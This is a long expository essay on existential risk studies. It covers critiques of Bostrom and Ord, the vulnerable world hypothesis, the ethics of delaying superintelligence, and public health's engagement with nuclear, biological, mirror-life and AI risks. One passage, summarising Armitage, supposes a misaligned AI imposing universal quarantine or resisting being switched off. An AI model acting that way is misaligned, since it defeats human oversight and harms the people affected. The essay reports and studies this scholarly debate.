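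In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked about threats in his survey. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in that survey and was still worried. They added that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so this was not strong evidence of what the profession thought, but Bostrom had at least asked about the risk. Etzioni still disagreed with much of their argument, but apologised for having quoted an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

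By then some researchers had started taking the subject more seriously. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI safety. Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk pledged $10 million for safety research, and academics applied for it. Rapid progress in deep learning probably helped as much as Bostrom's arguments did, since the researchers who told Khatchadourian they had changed their minds mostly talked about results they hadn't expected.

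### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and can't put a ball back after drawing it.

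Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to illustrate what he means by luck. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered the method, and somebody would eventually have used it.

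The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so, which would be over 8,000 people today. "Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade, so humanity could survive many of the catastrophes the hypothesis covers.

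| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Preventive policing |
| Type 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | A safe first strike | Global governance |
| Type 2b | Many people gain from actions that together cause devastation | Worse global warming | Regulation that every state enforces |
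| Type 0 | A technology or experiment has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that goes wrong | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

To illustrate preventive policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers send a drone or the police if they see something suspicious. Bostrom puts the annual cost at $140 a person, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also argues that it might be too late to start building such a system once a black ball appears, because construction would take years and the warning might come only days or hours ahead.

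Bostrom's discussion of surveillance alarmed many readers. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Cambridge centre, called extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution" and warned that aspiring autocrats could use the argument. They saw little evidence that mass surveillance had prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also pointed out that the people most likely to create dangerous technologies, in armed forces and large technology firms, are often those who would run the surveillance.

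Bostrom does not endorse the Panopticon. The article leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and "offers no judgment" about whether the arguments for surveillance and global governance outweigh those against. Bostrom warns that building such a system, even on standby, would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible, and he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an EA Forum essay that criticised the hypothesis, made the same defence, saying that Bostrom thinks mass surveillance would be necessary only if, for example, a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions.

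Bostrom's presentation still invited the reaction. The article appeared in a policy journal, and its opening list of policy implications included "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" as a requirement for general protection against inventions that let individuals kill on a massive scale. An official who read only that list would learn what surveillance could prevent but very little about how it could go wrong. A TED talk and a magazine article then brought the idea to a much wider audience.

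### The price of delay

Bostrom wrote about the harm of slow progress long before *Superintelligence*. In a 2003 article, "Astronomical Waste", he calculated that every delay in settling space means an enormous number of future lives are never lived. But he argued that safety matters far more than speed for a utilitarian who counts all those lives, because cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He noted that speed matters much more to someone who cares only about people who already exist, because they might die before the technology arrives.

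In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for if advanced technology had solved their practical problems. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he returns to the question of speed and adopts the person-affecting view. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ageing and disease. In his newsletter *Import AI 445* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes Bostrom's answer to those who say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies: "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

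The simplest version of the argument compares two life expectancies. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence arrived safely and cured ageing. If the launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone, it increases average life expectancy as long as

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *p* below about 97 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's fuller models add the option of waiting for better safety research. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved them, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 0.75 percentage points or more. A one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify waiting little more than a year, compared with 10 million years in the 2003 article. For many settings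 of the models, the best policy is to reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead* that a patient can accept or refuse a dangerous operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, without their agreement. He does not favour giving people radically longer lives "at the mere cost of a 95% probability that everyone is killed". The simple model also treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people with 1,400 years of life for the rest, a bargain hardly anyone would accept.

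Bostrom presents *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as only part of the answer. When he posted it online, he explained that he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but had left that for future work that "might never get done". In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is the correct one. The paper is also awkward for critics who think the field accepts terrible risks because it cares too much about future people, since leaving future people out of the analysis leads to a much greater tolerance for the risk of extinction.

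### *The Precipice* in the press and in politics

*The Precipice* came out in Britain on 5 March 2020, less than three weeks before the first national lockdown. *The New Yorker* said it seemed "made for the present moment". In *The Spectator*, Tom Chivers praised Ord for anticipating counterarguments and for his evident love of humanity. Bryan Appleyard of *The Sunday Times* thought the science was exemplary but was sceptical about some of the moral philosophy. He also doubted that a book could turn humanity away from its self-destructive habits.

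Journalists widely repeated Ord's 1 in 6 estimate of existential risk, often incorrectly. Cremer and Kemp complained that the media kept reporting it as the chance of extinction alone. Specialists were more critical of the numbers than journalists were. Baum admired the scholarship but not the risk estimates, and Thorstad later questioned whether a high risk supports Ord's priorities.

The main philosophical dispute was about what humanity should do once it is safe. Ord proposes that people first reduce existential risk to a very low level, which he calls existential security, and then take as long as they need for a "Long Reflection" on what the best future would be. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order doesn't work, because if an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's potential, people can't tell whether they have prevented one until they know what that potential is.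 They also note that the last chapter of Ord's book describes this potential largely in terms of settling space and improving on human nature.

These critics concede part of Ord's case. Almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would rule out most futures that anyone values, so people can work against both without agreeing on what the best future is. The difficulty arises with disputed cases, such as a stable low-technology society. If Ord dropped those cases, his 1 in 6 estimate would fall very little.

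In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2021, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old and quoted Ord's remark that the species is just old enough to get itself into serious trouble. The speech was mainly about climate change, since Britain was about to host the COP26 summit in Glasgow. Johnson used Ord's picture of a reckless young species but not his ranking of the dangers, which puts climate change far below AI. The speech gave the field good publicity, but it is weak evidence that the book changed what the government did.

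### *Democratising Risk*

Cremer and Kemp think the study of human extinction is important and overdue. Their target is what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the original and still the most influential way of studying existential risk. It combines three beliefs:

- A technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, especially if people become posthuman.
- Failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe.
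- People have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a failure, if necessary by exceptional measures.

They describe this as an "ideal type", meaning that few authors hold every part of it. This is a fair way to describe a tradition, but it makes the criticism harder to apply to any one person. Ord, for instance, shares much of the vision but also gives reasons unrelated to utilitarianism.

Cremer and Kemp next argue that few people share these beliefs. In a survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those would be total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. These figures show who calls themselves a transhumanist, but not how many people would like the future transhumanists describe, and Cremer and Kemp admit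 that nobody has asked the wider public. Bostrom's definition is better evidence for their argument, because it puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which would surprise most people.

The most serious charge is that the approach could justify dangerous policies. Cremer and Kemp observe that its supporters attribute most of the risk to new technology but seldom consider stopping it, because they think stopping is impossible or would itself be a catastrophe. Supporters instead prefer to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict years ahead which inventions will prove dangerous, or that speeding some up and slowing others down worldwide would be easier than a ban. As an example of a ban, they cite the 1976 convention against using weather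 and other environmental changes as weapons, which seems to have curtailed research. They also note that researchers in the field are more willing to restrict dangerous biology than AI, and suspect this is because AI is central to the future these researchers hope for.

Ord writes that giving up further technological progress would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". But he estimates the natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, and at that rate humanity could expect to last about a million years before a natural catastrophe ended it. Cremer and Kemp add that people might be able to defend themselves against asteroids and volcanoes without also developing every other dangerous technology.

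If stopping is out of the question, they argue, the only way left to stay safe is to control people. Governments often use emergencies to gain powers they then keep, which Kemp calls the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fear of sudden nuclear war led it to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Emergency powers don't seem to help much even in natural disasters. One study found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after accounting for the disaster's size and severity.

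In 2002 Bostrom argued that if a country insisted on developing a technology that could destroy the biosphere, others could treat the decision as an act of aggression and intervene first. Defenders of the field can reply that this is a last resort in an imaginary case, and that nobody in the field has proposed building the Panopticon or sacrificing a billion people for a slightly better chance of reaching the stars. That seems right, judging by the published record. Cremer and Kemp, however, worry about what others might do with the reasoning. They compare it to Marxism, noting that Marx never meant to justify Stalin. The nuclear precedent is also less one-sided than they suggest, because Russell and the Pugwash scientists used the threat of extinction to argue for treaties and disarmament.

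Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the study of why extinction would be bad and which futures would be good. They argue that researchers should state their moral assumptions, learn from disaster research and climate science, and recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs. They also want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss and approve the field's recommendations before governments adopt them. They expect citizens to be more cautious than their governments, and point to climate assemblies that recommended sweeping measures.

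Assemblies would be good at deciding which risks are worth taking and who should bear them. They are less obviously suited to technical questions, such as whether a new pathogen could spread. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of the most able individuals. But the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that admirers greatly overstate what the result shows about real groups.

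A common reply to the charge of narrowness is that people can oppose extinction without being utilitarians or transhumanists, and Cremer and Kemp agree. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause people, not because it would prevent future lives. But this reply supports only the prevention of extinction. It doesn't show that most of what matters lies in the distant future, or that a world without advanced technology would be a catastrophe.

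### Torres and the humanities

Torres had been a transhumanist and longtermist for about a decade before becoming the field's fiercest critic. In essays from 2021 onwards, Torres argues that longtermism makes every other problem seem small. If all that matters is how large and how good the future eventually becomes, the wars and genocides people recovered from were what Bostrom called "mere ripples", and almost anything that improves humanity's odds of spreading beyond Earth might be justified. Singer, who had praised *Superintelligence*, raised a similar worry in 2021, even though he is a utilitarian and doesn't object to adding up lives.

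In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a broader critique. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, to the detriment of people whom AI already harms. The movements do have members in common, since Bostrom and Sandberg both took part in the Extropians' online discussions in the 1990s. But the label also groups people who want to build superintelligence quickly with people who want to ban it, and the origins of an idea don't determine whether it is false.

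Bostrom apologised on 9 January 2023 for an email that made the charge about eugenics harder to dismiss, because he had sent it to the Extropians' list. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* reported that he "completely" repudiated it. Some readers objected that the apology left open whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. The dispute was also painful within effective altruism. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's apology*, a post on the EA Forum, described debating race and IQ as "exceptionally emotionally tough", and its writer did not plan to join in much of the discussion.

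The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to how the field talks about humanity as a single subject. Their short book *Calamity Theory* (2021) argues that researchers who follow Bostrom pay too little attention to how much more endangered some communities and ways of life are than others. They also distrust the transhumanist hope of escaping extinction by becoming something other than human. Cremer and Kemp cite the book on the resemblance between the field's ideas and Silicon Valley ideology.

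Bostrom did notice that a world can end locally. He writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the inventions that brought Europeans across the oceans could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. He gives the point one sentence before returning to humanity as a whole. Schuster and Woods have a good case that this focus leaves out most of the history of catastrophe. It is less clear that the omission is a mistake in a theory of extinction, which by definition would spare nobody. Their objection applies more strongly to collapse, where wealth and power greatly affect who survives and at whose expense.

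### What changed by 2026

Some researchers, including ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, now study extinction without a theory of the ideal future, as Cremer and Kemp asked. Work on vulnerability and connected systems has also grown, and Kemp has contributed to it. Not all of this is due to the critics, since Liu, Avin and their colleagues had published their frameworks three years before *Democratising Risk*. Shulman and Thornley also move in the critics' direction by arguing for ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

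The reluctance to consider stopping a technology has weakened. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and even Bostrom, in his 2026 paper, recommends a short pause in many of the cases he considers.

The field has also published and funded criticism of itself. Cremer and Kemp both worked at its leading institutes when they wrote *Democratising Risk*, which was reprinted in an open-access anthology of the field's research (Cremer and Kemp 2024) with a new summary that calls the dominant approach undemocratic and aligned with the interests of elites. Thorstad developed his objections at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, and in 2022 effective altruists offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. But a prize doesn't do much for a junior researcher whose next contract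 depends on the same few donors. When Cremer and Kemp released their paper, they wrote on the EA Forum that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, partly for fear of losing money from effective altruist donors.

Who does the research, who pays for it and who decides what to recommend seem to have changed less. No major institute appears to routinely submit its policy recommendations to a citizens' assembly. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions also remain the standard citations, even in work that does not use the ideas of posthumanity or space settlement. A separate complaint, that the field describes too many problems in the language of security, has affected how governments write about these risks more than how philosophers do.

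## Public health and existential risk

In December 1980, more than twenty years before Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", six Soviet and American doctors met in Geneva to work out how their profession could help prevent nuclear war. The organisation they started, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), is still the best precedent for treating a threat to humanity as a public health problem. Public health and existential risk studies have since worked together mainly on pandemics. Both fields aim to prevent disasters rather than respond to them afterwards, but they differ over what counts as good evidence and whether a health budget should protect people who may not be born for thousands of years.

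### Physicians against nuclear war

IPPNW's founders, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Yevgeny Chazov of the Soviet Union, were cardiologists who had known each other for years. The Nobel Foundation's profile, *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1986), lists the rules agreed on at the Geneva meeting. Members would concern themselves only with nuclear war, acting on their professional commitment to protect life. The organisation would include doctors from East and West and give everyone the same facts. It could recommend steps to prevent nuclear war but would not take a position on specific government policies. By 1985 it represented more than 145,000 health professionals, with groups in 40 countries.

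International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. In his *Acceptance Speech* (1985), Chazov called nuclear war "the final epidemic" and said that the Hippocratic Oath did not allow doctors to keep silent about it. The reasoning was that doctors can't treat millions of burned people if the hospitals have burned too, so prevention is all that medicine can offer. Unlike Parfit's and Bostrom's arguments, this one doesn't depend on concern for future generations, so a doctor who cares only about living patients has reason enough to accept it.

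The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1985) praised the doctors for spreading "authoritative information" and stated the committee's belief that this had increased public opposition to nuclear weapons, but gave no measure of the increase. The organisation also had trouble looking neutral. Chazov was a deputy health minister, and the Soviet government welcomed the prize, though it had refused to let the dissident Andrei Sakharov collect his in 1975, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nobel peace Prize Won by Anti-War Physicians*. The doctors' 1985 "medical prescription", reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Doctors' Group Gets Peace Prize* (1985), was a freeze on nuclear tests, which Moscow was also proposing.

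The World Health Organization (WHO) supported the doctors from early on. It distributed their reports and, according to the Nobel *Award ceremony speech*, called preventing atomic war the most important task in health policy. WHO published its own reports on nuclear war and health in 1983, 1987 and 1993, but has published none since. Its mandate to work on the subject lapsed in 2020, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *We need to end nuclear weapons before they end us* (2025).

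In May 2025 WHO's member states voted by 86 to 14, with 28 abstentions, to have the old reports updated. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, according to the country list in IPPNW's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025). Russia, Britain, France and North Korea voted against, China, India, Pakistan and Israel abstained, and the United States did not vote. The British delegate argued that everyone already knew a nuclear war would be devastating, and that a new study would duplicate other UN work when WHO was short of money. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that "a constant reminder would also be important" (Fletcher, *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts*, 2025).

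The World Health Assembly's resolution *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025) uses the phrase "existential threat to humanity" only in its preamble, when recalling what governments had said at a UN summit the year before. Many supporters were thinking of harm that had already happened. Algeria's delegate spoke of cancers near old French test sites in the Sahara, and Samoa's spoke of Pacific islanders still dying from the effects of testing. The People's Health Movement's *PHM Statement at the WHA78* (2025) called nuclear weapons a product of "exploitation, colonialism, and corporate impunity". Such arguments helped to win the vote, though existential risk researchers rarely make them.

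### Global catastrophic biological risk

Health security specialists, who prepare for epidemics and biological attacks, adopted one of the field's central concepts in 2017. In *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security defined a global catastrophic biological risk as an event in which biological agents "could lead to sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster beyond the collective capability" of governments and the private sector to control. The agents may emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or be released deliberately. Such an event, if unchecked, would cause great suffering, loss of life, and lasting damage to governments, economies, international relations or security.

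The definition sets no minimum death toll. It depends on whether anyone could bring the event under control, so the same disease might qualify in a world with weak health systems but not in one with strong ones. In one of ten commentaries published with the definition, Megan Palmer and colleagues at Stanford similarly warned that fragile health systems could turn a manageable outbreak into a catastrophe. However, officials can't apply the test until they have tried to control the outbreak. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wrote that these events "do not come with warning labels", and that people might not recognise one that went on to kill 100 million.

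Open Philanthropy paid for the Johns Hopkins work, and the category soon spread to related organisations. In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security group, describes a programme built on the category. The GHS Index, which scores countries on their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks, uses the Johns Hopkins essay to explain what its indicators are for. Jaime Yassif, who wrote one of the 2017 commentaries for Open Philanthropy, later became a vice-president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) uses a definition closer to existential risk, covering events that could endanger civilisation's long-term survival.

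The definition therefore changed what a handful of organisations study and what one large donor funds, but there is less evidence that it changed what health ministries do. In *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases*, the Johns Hopkins centre itself described the concern as belonging to a "discrete set of scientists and organizations", mainly in Europe and the United States.

### What it costs to save a year of life

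In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute tried to assess extinction risk in health economists' terms. They asked how much it would cost to save one year of healthy life by reducing the risk of extinction from biological weapons, and whether that was a better use of money than preventing smaller attacks.

With no past cases to count, they estimated the risk in three ways:

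- They took the median answers from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, which were a 2 per cent chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 and 0.05 per cent from a natural one.
- They started from an official American assessment of how often laboratory research might cause a pandemic, scaled it up to include deliberate misuse and other countries, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe.
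- They extended the statistical pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks to events that kill more than five billion people, and assumed that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

The cost of a life-year is then

*C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*),

where *C* is the money spent, *N* the expected number of such events in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each, and *R* the fraction of the risk that the money removes. For *C* they used $250 billion, their estimate for a century of bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. They assumed that this would remove 1 per cent of the extinction risk. For *L* they used 10¹⁶ life-years, roughly what 10 billion people would live through in the lifespan of a typical mammal species. With a 2 per cent risk, the money saves two trillion life-years in expectation, at 12.5 cents each.

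They then repeated the calculation with future costs and benefits discounted, for policymakers who care mostly about people alive now or soon.

| Source of the estimate | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, no discounting | At 1% a year | At 5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 | $0.125–$5 | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31–$1,600 | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |
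| Past wars and attacks | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18–$50 | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Without discounting, even the highest cost estimate is well below the $100,000 per year of healthy life that rich countries usually consider reasonable. By the same method, preventing attacks that kill up to ten people costs at least $25 million per life-year, and preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands costs $250,000 to $2.5 million.

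With discounting, only the survey's estimates stay below $100,000 per life-year, and the survey is the weakest of the three sources. Its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe, and nobody had tested how well they judged probabilities. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that ordinary health care is better value on their more conservative estimates, but they still conclude that biosecurity money should go to the worst cases rather than to small attacks. That conclusion holds for attacks that kill a few people. It is much less secure for attacks that kill tens of thousands, which on the laboratory estimates could be cheaper to prevent per life-year than extinction.

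Their break-even point also looks wrong, and it makes their case seem weaker than it is. They write that reducing the risk is worthwhile for a short-sighted policymaker if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 per cent a century. But at a 5 per cent discount rate, their own figures give a cost of $100,000 per life-year at a risk of about 1 in 4,000 a century, some forty times lower.

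The highest and lowest estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 12,000, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that all the estimates could be wrong by several more orders of magnitude. They call their 1 in 10,000 assumption "somewhat arbitrary". The 1 per cent reduction in risk is also a guess, because nobody knows how much better clinics would help against a weapon designed to defeat them. They sensibly recommend spending on research into the risk before committing large sums.

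The comparison also leaves out ordinary pandemics, whose prevention is the strongest reason to fund the same health systems. The World Bank estimated that bringing these systems up to standard would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. If one pandemic a century killed 15 million people, and each lost ten years of life, preventing a fifth of that harm would save 30 million life-years, at about $8,300 each. That benefit could justify spending the $250 billion even without considering extinction.

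### What COVID-19 showed about preparedness

*For the Good of the Globe*, an article on states' moral reasons to prevent biological catastrophes, cites WHO's estimate of 15 million excess deaths associated with COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and blames part of the harm on poor international coordination. McLaughlin and Beck cite the economist Joseph Stiglitz's observation that a country's GDP had little correlation with how many people it lost. The GHS Index had ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness in 2019, and both then suffered badly. Two cases are not enough to discredit the index, but laboratories and stockpiles are of limited use if leaders don't act on what they are told.

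Yassif and colleagues call the pandemic a "warning shot" for which the world was "woefully unprepared". That supports the field's claim that governments neglect severe events they haven't seen recently. It provides little evidence about extinction, since the disease killed only about one person in 500.

Governments responded by adopting a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) reports that they also raised their membership fees by 20 per cent. They approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, which has to cover all of WHO's regular programmes. *Mapping the global public health intelligence landscape*, a survey of the teams that watch for new outbreaks, found considerable uncertainty about whether the work they took on during the pandemic would continue. Respondents thought it would depend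 on political commitment and long-term funding.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They called for a broad discussion about the bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published with a technical report of about 300 pages. Nobody yet knew how to make mirror bacteria, and the scientists expected the technology to be at least ten years away, and possibly thirty.

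Some of them were giving up their own plans. Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and changed direction, according to Common Dreams. The group also included Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins centre, and David Relman, one of the 2017 commentators. Both had helped to define global catastrophic biological risks and were now applying the idea to a particular case.

Two of the 38, writing in Think Global Health, report that as far as they know all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a meeting in Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. This condition reverses the usual burden of proof, under which critics must show that research is dangerous.

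The 38 scientists had an easier task than people worried about nuclear weapons or AI, because few careers depended on mirror bacteria and no company was selling them. The main expected benefit of the science is new medicines, which require only individual mirror molecules. Those molecules can't reproduce, and the scientists want research on them to continue. The case therefore shows that scientists can act early on a hypothetical danger when doing so requires little sacrifice, but it doesn't show whether they would give up something valuable. If no mirror organism ever appears, nobody will know whether the warning was the reason.

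Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line. Work on mirror molecules and on building ordinary cells from scratch could together make a mirror cell easier to create, even if nobody intends it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the UN's scientific advisory board, which concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing" and that progress could widen the range of people able to attempt it. Writers in Think Global Health want funders to refuse to support attempts to create mirror bacteria and governments to write rules, because voluntary restraint won't stop someone who means harm. Policy is at an early stage. In November 2026 RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), which mainly explains to officials what mirror life is.

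### Health journals on AI and extinction

IPPNW's approach has also extended to AI. In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) describe three ways that misusing AI could harm health: manipulation and surveillance, weapons that choose their own targets, and job losses. They treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn the full range of human tasks, as a separate danger that might harm or subjugate humanity. BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* summarises their demand for a moratorium on AI research until it is properly regulated. Ruth Mitchell chaired IPPNW's board, and Carlos Umaña, another of the five authors, was its co-president.

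The evidence behind these warnings is uneven. Much research links unemployment to worse health, so public health specialists can say a good deal about the likely effects if AI puts millions of people out of work. Their warning about AGI rests on a general argument about machines more intelligent than people, a subject on which doctors have no special knowledge.

Richard Armitage, a public health researcher at Nottingham, divides the danger from AGI into misuse and misalignment in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025). People might use AGI to attack hospital computers, spread false health information or obtain weapons. A misaligned system might pursue a good aim in a terrible way, for example by imposing universal quarantine to stop infections, or might resist attempts to switch it off. Armitage proposes that health professionals form a coalition to document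 AI's effects on health and explain them to politicians and the public, as International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) did with the effects of nuclear war.

Armitage points out that doctors have public trust and international networks, but IPPNW's authority came from knowledge its members already had. They had treated burns and radiation sickness and knew how many beds a city's hospitals had. A coalition on AI would have comparable authority on biological weapons, hospital security and unemployment, but it would have to rely on AI researchers, who disagree with each other, for its views about loss of control. In *Global health in the age of AI*, Faerron Guzmán (2024) suggests a role that fits health workers better. He accepts that AI poses existential risks and asks the global health community to make sure AI governance protects vulnerable people and reduces inequality.

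The most ambitious proposal is for a new medical specialty. *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?* (Kellis, 2025), in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, begins with an imaginary doctor whose patients are anxious about climate change and who wonders whether to leave medicine to work on threats to humanity. Kellis would rather such doctors stayed and practised "extinction medicine", usually as a second specialty. They would assess whether claimed threats are credible, help prevent those that are, train colleagues, and support people who despair about the future.

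Kellis notes that surgeons train for nearly a decade while people who work to protect humanity from extinction need no training, and that no profession has accepted a duty to prevent extinction. He attributes the gap partly to ethics, since medicine emphasises duties to one's patients while existential risk studies emphasises impartial utilitarianism. He proposes extending the idea of a patient to everyone who has lived or could ever live. He imagines a world where everybody has a century of perfect well-being but humanity dies out in 200 years. He says these people would not be healthy, because health includes helping the species to survive.

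Most doctors would probably find that hard to accept, since nobody in this world is ill. Calling the early extinction a disease doesn't explain what a doctor should do about it, though it may be a tragedy. The skills Kellis lists also range from disaster medicine to moral philosophy and law, and a specialist who mastered them would never see enough cases to learn which interventions worked. Training some public health doctors in catastrophic risk would provide most of the benefit without a new specialty.

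### Testing the call for collaboration

The most direct attempt to bring the public health and existential risk communities together is Armitage's *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* (2026), which *BMJ Global Health* accepted after peer review. Armitage argues that both communities want to protect the health of populations and reduce health inequities, that global catastrophes would worsen existing inequalities, and that closer cooperation would make health systems more resilient. Armitage now has a Cambridge studentship named after Martin Rees.

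Public health and existential risk researchers both aim at prevention, but they are used to different evidence. Public health agencies usually rely on trials, disease records, or comparisons between places that did and didn't adopt a policy, but nobody can run a trial on extinction. Health journals also don't always handle existential risk estimates carefully. *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats* gives Ord's estimate of existential risk as "16.67%" and calls it "imminent", though Ord's 1 in 6 was a rough personal judgement about the next hundred years.

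Weak evidence makes priorities very hard to set, although the response to mirror life showed that it is not a reason to ignore a danger. Applied to the 8.3 billion people alive today, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the risk of biological extinction imply from about 130 expected deaths a year to 1.7 million. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so the extinction risk could deserve more attention than tuberculosis or almost none. The choice depends on an informal survey and an arbitrary assumption.

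Health ministries normally set priorities by the burden of disease, which is the amount of healthy life that people are losing now. Extinction has no present burden, and neither did COVID-19 in 2018, so a ministry that used only this measure would never prepare for anything new. The field's usual alternative is to count future life-years, but 10¹⁶ of them would outweigh almost any treatment for a living patient. Counting expected deaths among people alive now, or likely to be born within a few decades, avoids both problems, although it leaves the ministry with the very wide range above.

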